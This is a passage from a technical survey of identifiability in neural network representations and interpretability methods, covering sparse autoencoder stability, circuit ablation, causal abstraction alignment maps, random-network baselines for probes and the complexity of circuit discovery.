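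Linear identifiability is enough for some purposes. If a weighted sum of the entries of f(x) separates true statements from false ones, another weighted sum of the entries of Af(x) does so equally well. But lengths and angles are not identifiable. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity, a common measure of how alike two representations are, is 0. The matrix A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first entry, turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is

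(2 × 2 − 1 × 1)/(√5 × √5) = 0.6.

Both versions belong to models that make identical predictions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) also warns that, under current theory, next-token prediction identifies a representation at best up to an invertible linear map, which need not be a rotation. Training may still favour some versions over others, for instance by penalizing large weights, but then the similarity between representations reflects the training procedure as well as the data.

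Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. As they expected, the models' representations were closer to linearly related in the last layer than in three earlier layers. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because models of different sizes have representations of different lengths and don't make identical predictions.

### Predictions that are close but not equal

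Separately trained models never agree exactly, so the theorem is useful only if nearly equal predictions imply nearly equivalent representations. This depends on how closeness is measured. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average loss in log-probability from using one model's predictions when the other's are correct.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while no linear map brings one model's representations close to the other's. In their construction, each label has its own cluster of representations, and the second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement. As the label vectors g(y) get longer, both models become almost certain of the same label for each input, so their predictions converge even though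 the clusters do not move.

In a simulation of this construction, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations, after applying the best linear maps, stayed at about 0.001. A correlation of 1 would mean the representations were linearly equivalent.

Something similar happened in two image classifiers trained from different random seeds. One placed its cluster of trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. These networks had only two numbers in their last layer, which leaves little room for clusters, and their predictions were not especially close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. In simulations, wider networks learned more similar representations.

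The KL divergence misses such differences because it gives almost no weight to improbable labels. Suppose one model gives an absurd next word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. The word's score relative to a likely word then differs by 13.8 between the models, but this adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore measure closeness by the root-mean-square difference between the models' scores, after shifting each set of scores to average zero. They prove that a small distance of this kind does imply nearly linearly equivalent representations, provided that the scores vary enough in every direction of the representation. A small KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee, and only if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ. The squared distance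 is then at most

4(log τ)²/τ × the KL divergence.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would still allow a squared distance of more than 23,000.

This matters for distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to copy a "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues compared students that minimized the KL divergence with students that matched the teacher's scores. On a set of natural images with 100 classes, the KL students were 48% accurate and the score-matching students 49%, but their representations' correlations with the teacher's were 0.52 and 0.76 respectively. On images of birds, a linear classifier could predict attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representations. It did only slightly better than chance (3%) on the KL students' representations, but the best score-matching students came within 17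 percentage points of the teacher.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the measure. On the bird images, the score-matching students ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence, so part of the gap may come from easier training. The experiments also used small image models, and the size of the effect in distilled language models has not yet been measured.

### Earlier layers and true factors

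The linear theorem covers only the last layer. Nelson and colleagues extend the analysis to earlier layers by assuming that the layers after the one being studied roughly preserve distances. If they preserve distances exactly, and two trained networks always give the same output, then the distance between any two inputs' representations equals the distance between their outputs and is the same in both networks. Because all these distances match, the two networks' representations can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift.

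If the rest of the network may stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the representations agree up to such a rigid motion with an error of at most

ε = C√(2L + L²),

where C does not depend on L. The square root makes this guarantee demanding. Even a distortion of 1% allows an error of 0.14C, and a distortion of 10% allows 0.46C. The assumption is hard to check, and it seems doubtful for classifiers, whose purpose is to give very different pictures of a cat nearly the same output. It is more plausible for autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it.

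Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem by training pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits and varying how far the decoder could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion agreed more closely, as the theorem predicts. They also compared larger, independently trained models. The table gives the average error after the best alignment of each kind, as a fraction of the representation's overall width.

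| Pair of models | Reordering only | Rigid motion | Any linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Pythia-160M) | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Image classifiers (ResNet-18) | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

The first three alignments use matched inputs from both models, while ICA processes each model separately to look for its preferred axes. ICA achieved 59% of the best rigid motion's improvement for the masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, and 25% for the language models. For the language models, the best linear map removed only 40% of the error that remained after reordering, though Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment as excellent.

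Structural identifiability further requires that the true factors be independent and not normal, that the process generating the data roughly preserve distances, and that the autoencoder reconstruct its inputs perfectly. ICA then approximately recovers the factors, up to order and sign. These assumptions avoid the earlier impossibility results because mixing uniform factors by converting them to normal ones and back distorts distances, which limits how much mixing can go undetected. The factors must not be normal because a pure rotation does not distort distances.

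The assumption about distances holds for some simple images. If a white square moves across a black background, each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square's size also varies, the distortion is limited as long as size and position stay within a fixed range.

On four standard sets of images with known factors, Nelson and colleagues measured how much each learned number depended on a single factor. An ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.39 alone and 0.65 after ICA, while the best of three specialized methods averaged 0.59. On the one dataset of real photographs, however, a specialized method scored 0.51 and ICA scored 0.44. They also used the known factors to choose each method's settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

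### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers often look for a language model's concepts with a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each activation vector h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F + b,

where the d's are learned directions called features, b is a constant vector, and most of the z's are zero for any given input. The set of features is the dictionary, and it usually contains many more features than h has entries.

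Sparsity can make a dictionary unique even then. Suppose h has two entries and is always a multiple of one of three features. The data lie on three lines through the origin, and these lines give the directions of the features. If two features could be active at once, with coefficients of either sign, the data could fill the plane, and many other dictionaries would reconstruct the data perfectly.

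Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein proved a general version in 2006. If at most k features are active at a time, any 2k features are linearly independent, and the data include enough examples of every combination of k features, then the dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its features. The second condition guarantees that each activation h has only one sparse description. Subtracting two different descriptions of h would give a combination of at most 2k features, with nonzero coefficients, that equals zero, which contradicts linear independence.

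Real sparse autoencoders fall well outside these conditions. With 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations of active features, although later theorems require far fewer of them in the data. The reconstruction is approximate, and related features may share a small subspace, which breaks the second condition. Training may also fail to find the best dictionary.

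*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) gave early evidence of consistency, reporting that its training runs gave similar results with two random seeds. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement in larger dictionaries. They paired the features of two runs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the two features and between the directions that reconstruct them.

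By this standard, two runs on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of about 33,000 features. On Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30% of 131,000 features. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others.

Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or more active features. It was higher for an older design that penalizes the total size of the z's than for the newer TopK design, which keeps only the k largest. A feature that appears in only one run can look meaningful. One run contained a feature for definite articles and similar words in legal text, and this description predicted well when the feature would be active. Its closest match in the other run was a poorly explained feature for punctuation and short connecting words.

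Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% average is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and compared only the directions used for reconstruction.

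The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their lower frequency.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima in which training can settle. If so, there might be a unique best dictionary that training fails to find, and the benefit of longer training fits this account. Gerasimov and colleagues instead suggest that several dictionaries describe the same region about equally well, so the region is identifiable but the individual features are not. In their simulations, features confined to a small subspace behaved this way. In GPT-2, the unstable features of different runs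 also spanned similar subspaces, but those subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so some overlap is unsurprising. Both explanations could be partly true.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, the new autoencoders reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders and contained few unstable features. Selecting features for recurrence improves statistical identifiability by design. But all the runs share an architecture and encourage sparsity, which could make a feature recur even if the language model does not use it in its computations.

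## Which mechanism a network uses

Developers want to know what a network represents and how it turns those representations into an output. On the second question, they have an advantage over ecologists and economists because a trained network is a structural causal model whose equations they can read. Its variables are its units' activations, its equations are the calculations in each layer, and its only randomness comes from the choice of input. Developers can set any activation to any value, run the rest of the network and record the result, so no hidden confounder can distort the effect.

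Every individual effect of this kind is therefore identifiable. But a large network has billions of them, and listing them all would not help a reader understand it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, look for short descriptions that account for many effects. Several incompatible descriptions can account for the same effects, so an explanation may not be identifiable even when every effect is.

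### Circuits, causal abstractions and probes

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation, which means disabling all the components outside it, for instance by setting their activations to 0, and checking whether the output stays the same. They still have to work out what the circuit computes.

Researchers who study causal abstraction work in the opposite direction, first proposing an algorithm and then looking for parts of the network that correspond to its steps. They test the match with interchange interventions, which set an internal component to the value it takes on a different input. If the component holds the result of a certain step, the network's output should change as the algorithm's does when that step's result is replaced with the one from the other input. The share of tests in which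 the outputs agree is the interchange-intervention accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents this theory as a common language for the field and a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

A probe is a simple, often linear model that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use that information.

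### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example of a circuit that ablation can't identify. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either component alone is enough to produce it.

The four possible circuits contain neither component, A alone, B alone, or both. Disabling B leaves Y equal to A, which equals X, so {A} passes the ablation test. {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because there is nothing to disable. Only the empty circuit fails. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B doesn't change the model, so no criterion that treats the two components alike can break the tie.

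Interventions on single components do identify the circuit. Suppose we set A to 1 while X is 0. The model outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't include A. The table gives the share of inputs on which each circuit predicts the wrong output, assuming X is 1 half the time.

| Circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
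| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {B} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only {A, B} is right every time. It is also the largest of the four circuits, so anyone who preferred smaller circuits would have chosen a different one.

The difference would matter if Y were a harmful behaviour, because developers who had settled on {A} might disable A and find that the behaviour continued through B. Researchers have found that disabling a component that seemed important in a larger network can leave the output unchanged because other components compensate. They call this the hydra effect.

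Even when the circuit is known, its interpretation may be uncertain. If two components, A and B, determine an output Y and are always equal in ordinary operation, records of their values show only that Y is 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. Four of the 16 possible rules for combining two binary values fit these records: "A or B", "A and B", "A" and "B". Setting A to 1 and B to 0, and then the reverse, shows which rule is correct.

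### Interpretability tasks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes the example by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. An interpretability task has three parts:

- a distribution μ over queries, which are questions such as "what is the output if A is set to 1?"
- a class E of admissible explanations, such as all the circuits in the network
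- a measure D of the error in an explanation's answers

The risk of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)], with q drawn from μ.

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class has the lowest risk, apart from symmetries the investigator accepted in advance. If the five columns of the table are equally likely queries, the risks are 0.7 for the empty circuit, 0.2 for {A}, 0.2 for {B} and 0 for {A, B}, so the task is identifiable. If the first column is the only query, three circuits tie at a risk of 0.

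The common methods differ in all three parts.

| Method | Queries | Admissible explanations | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | What property does the input have, given the activations? | Linear or other simple classifiers | Wrong predictions |
| Circuit discovery | What is the output when everything outside the circuit is disabled? | Subsets of the network | Difference between output distributions |
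| Causal abstraction | What is the output after an interchange intervention? | Ways of matching an algorithm to the network | Share of wrong outputs |

The lowest risk also needs checking. If it is high, the best admissible explanation is poor even if it is unique.

The paper distinguishes two causes of non-identifiability. In underspecification, the class of explanations is so flexible that many of them fit the same data. This mainly affects methods like probing, and the remedy is to restrict the class. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as in the example of A and B, and the remedy is to use more discriminating queries. If some explanation in the class answers every query correctly, adding queries can reduce the number of such explanations but never increase it.

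It may be hard to know which queries to add. Suppose that five components copy X, and the output is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Of the 32 possible circuits, 26 pass the ablation test. Setting one component at a time rules out only the ten circuits with two components. The other 16 pass because changing a single component never changes their output. Setting pairs of components to 1 while X is 0 rules out all but the full circuit. A network with 1,000 components has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, and an investigator doesn't know in advance how many components must be set at once.

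The mechanism a trained network uses can also be unidentifiable. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively through the possible explanations of very small networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they found many incompatible circuits and algorithms, even in networks with random weights, and many circuits remained when they required both accuracy and minimality. Because the search was exhaustive, it can't have missed a better explanation. Exhaustive search is impossible in large networks, so no one knows how many competing explanations they have.

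Researchers often measure how much of an input's influence on the output passes through a particular component. This quantity is identifiable because they specify the intervention completely, but it doesn't identify where the mechanism is located, since another component might be able to perform the same function.

### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

The interchange interventions used in causal abstraction can distinguish A from B, but a step of an algorithm rarely corresponds to a single unit of a network. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They carry out the interchange on some of the new numbers and convert the result back into activations. Most have used linear maps, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

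Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The theorem assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable (as with texts and digital images), that every layer gives different inputs different activations, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. It also assumes that the algorithm's steps can follow the order of the network's layers.

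An unrestricted map can fit the wrong algorithm. For example, a network might receive two bits, store them as the activations h₁ and h₂, and output 1 if h₁ and h₂ differ by more than 0.5, which happens only when the bits are different. The proposed algorithm computes V, which is 1 if both bits are 1, and then outputs 1 if at least one bit is 1 and V is 0. This algorithm gives the same outputs as the network, but the network never computes V.

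Let the map convert the activations into two numbers, V and a code for the original input. Ordinary inputs produce four combinations of V and the code. Interchange interventions produce four more, which mix the V of one input with the code of another:

| Code from input | V after the interchange | Output the algorithm requires | Activations the map could assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | (5, 5) |
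| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (6, 6) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (7, 7) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (5, 0) |

The activations in the last column never occur in ordinary use. The algorithm can pass every test because the map acts as a lookup table, sending each mixed combination to unused activations that happen to give the required output.

No linear map can do this. Replacing the value of V for the input (1, 1) with its value for (0, 0) should produce the output 1, and the reverse replacement should produce 0. Under a linear map, these two interchanges change the activations by equal and opposite amounts. Since h₁ and h₂ are originally equal for both inputs, the difference between them after the interchange has the same size in both cases, so the network must give the same output.

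Sutter and colleagues also tested whether gradient-based training finds such maps. In one task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to output "true" if the lists matched in both pairs or in neither. They tried to map the network to an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the answers. With linear maps, the interchange-intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, so the results of the two checks seemed easier to find in the earlier layers. With flexible non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. The most flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights.

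The other main task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence names two people and then says that one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first determines the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size. It also fitted trained models that were too small to learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network performs the task correctly.

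One algorithm for the list task, which copies the first list and then does everything else in one step, stayed near 50% with all the maps. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists but not that training will find it, and further experiments suggested that the maps were too small for this algorithm. In the language task, the maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A map that works only for familiar names looks more like the lookup table above than like a description of the model. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore useful, but it isn't a complete safeguard, because the maps for the list task did work on new lists.

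Linear maps gave more believable results in the language task. As the largest model learned to name the recipient, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. They recommend them when researchers have reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do this.

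### Random networks as a baseline for probes

Networks with random weights can serve as a baseline for any of these methods. If a method finds an equally good explanation in a random network, its success with the trained one is weak evidence of what training produced. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study that showed a similar problem in brain imaging. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed apparent responses to the emotions in parts of its brain, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance.

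The paper proposes a simple statistical test. The investigator applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized copies, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, it can still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The copies need no training, so the test takes little compute.

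It changed the conclusions of three probing experiments, each with 100 randomized networks:

- **Sentiment.** Linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from the activations of BERT, a language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the randomized networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Probes classified words in BERT as nouns, verbs and so on. Only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized networks, and by a much smaller margin than the comparison with a naive guess had suggested.
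- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The randomized copies kept the trained model's word vectors, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing these vectors through random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

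Probes do well on random networks because these networks pass on much of their input. A random layer scrambles the words of a review but still gives different words different activations, and a probe can learn which activation patterns occur in positive reviews. Chance accuracy is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what the network computes, because a probe can beat it using information that was already in the words.

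The sentiment result doesn't rule out that BERT computes something about sentiment. Its advantage over the randomized networks grew in the later layers, and a larger experiment might find it significant. The geography result shows that a difference can be highly significant and still be small. In both cases, the size of the improvement over the random networks is more informative than the p-value.

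The baseline also determines what a positive result means. Randomizing every weight tests whether training matters. Keeping the word vectors, as in the geography experiment, tests whether the later layers add anything. Other baselines shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network. None of these baselines shows whether the network uses the information a probe finds; testing that requires an intervention.

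### The cost of finding a circuit

Even a well-defined circuit may take too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that also form a large part of the transformers behind today's language models. One of the problems they study is to take a network, one input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input, or report that none exists.

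A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but finding one is harder because a network with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets of neurons. Adolfi and colleagues prove that many versions of the problem are NP-hard, and limiting the number of layers doesn't make them feasible. Many queries also remain intractable when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest in size, or when a randomized algorithm only has to be usually right.

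Some queries are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed answer can require a long search. A global circuit has to match the network on every possible input, whereas a local circuit only has to match it on a given set. If the network takes 100 binary values, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs to check. A circuit that matches the network on every input tested may fail on others, and Adolfi and colleagues think this helps explain why circuits that look accurate in experiments often turn out to be inaccurate.

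Less demanding queries are feasible, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. A minimal circuit contains no smaller circuit that also works. Removing each neuron separately doesn't prove that a circuit is minimal, because two neurons can cancel each other's effects. If one adds 1 to the output and the other subtracts 1, removing either changes the output, but removing both does not. A quasi-minimal circuit only has to contain one known breaking point, a neuron whose removal stops the circuit from working, and it may include neurons that contribute nothing.

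Quasi-minimal circuits are easy to find for a single input. Removing the neurons one by one, in any fixed order, must break the behaviour at some point, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

The procedure's speed does not make the mechanism identifiable. In the two-pathway example, if A comes first in the list, the procedure removes A without any effect, cannot then remove B, and returns {B}. If B comes first, it returns {A}. As in Cole's lapwing example, the answer depends on an arbitrary starting point.

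The hardness results are about the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze than the networks in the proofs. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers don't yet know which special properties of real networks they could exploit. They also show how to convert some of the hard problems into well-studied ones that existing methods can often solve in practice.

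*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. A guarantee that a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour would remove the doubt about untested inputs, but it wouldn't make the circuit unique, since {A} and {B} both provably give the right output for every value of X.

### How much uniqueness an explanation needs

Many researchers would respond to these results by choosing among the remaining explanations as scientists usually do, preferring simplicity, generality or other explanatory virtues. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) develops criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that these criteria can restrict the class of explanations or give some a higher prior probability, but argues that they don't always single out one explanation.

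The exact tie between A and B is artificial. In a real network, one pathway would almost always be slightly simpler, and a preference for simplicity would select it. This is worse in one respect, because the investigator would get a unique answer, such as {A}, even though the network uses both pathways. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one of two explanations that agree on every intervention of interest, but it is a poor substitute for running an intervention on which they disagree, particularly in a network, where such experiments are easy to run.

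Restricting the admissible explanations carries the same danger. If only the empty circuit and {A} were admissible, {A} would be selected, but only because the investigator had excluded the alternatives. A restriction to linear maps is more defensible, since there is independent evidence that networks represent many features linearly. But there is also evidence that they represent some features in other ways, which a linear map would miss. Investigators should therefore report the restriction as an assumption. They can partly test it by adding queries, since a class that excludes the right explanation will often have a high minimum risk. In the two-pathway example, {A} is wrong 20% of the time when all five queries are used.

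Others question whether uniqueness matters. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two approaches. The pragmatic approach aims for interventions that do well on specific safety-related tasks, while the ambitious approach aims for a complete understanding of the mechanism. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps developers predict or control the network.

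Finding one of several working mechanisms is often enough. A developer who wants advance warning that Y will be 1 can monitor A alone, even though monitoring B would work equally well. But an explanation that identifies only A fails a developer who wants to prevent Y from being 1, because that requires disabling both A and B. An explanation's usefulness for one purpose is no evidence that it will be useful for another, and safety work often depends on how a network will behave after someone has changed it. Claims of usefulness also need a random-network baseline, as the sentiment probes did.

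Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should discover it. *Causal Abstraction* defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that the realist view may be correct, and argues that realists have the most reason to care about identifiability. If there is one true algorithm, the evidence has to rule out the alternatives before anyone can claim to have found it.

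Some explanations that pass the same tests are compatible. For example, a coarser description of the two-pathway model treats A and B as a single variable that copies X and determines Y. It agrees with the fuller description for every intervention that sets A and B to the same value, and it doesn't cover other interventions. Both descriptions are true. The explanations {A} and {B} do conflict, because each implies that the other component has no effect. When several explanations survive, investigators can compare their predictions for untried interventions. If the predictions differ, investigators can run the experiment or, if that isn't feasible, report all the surviving explanations.
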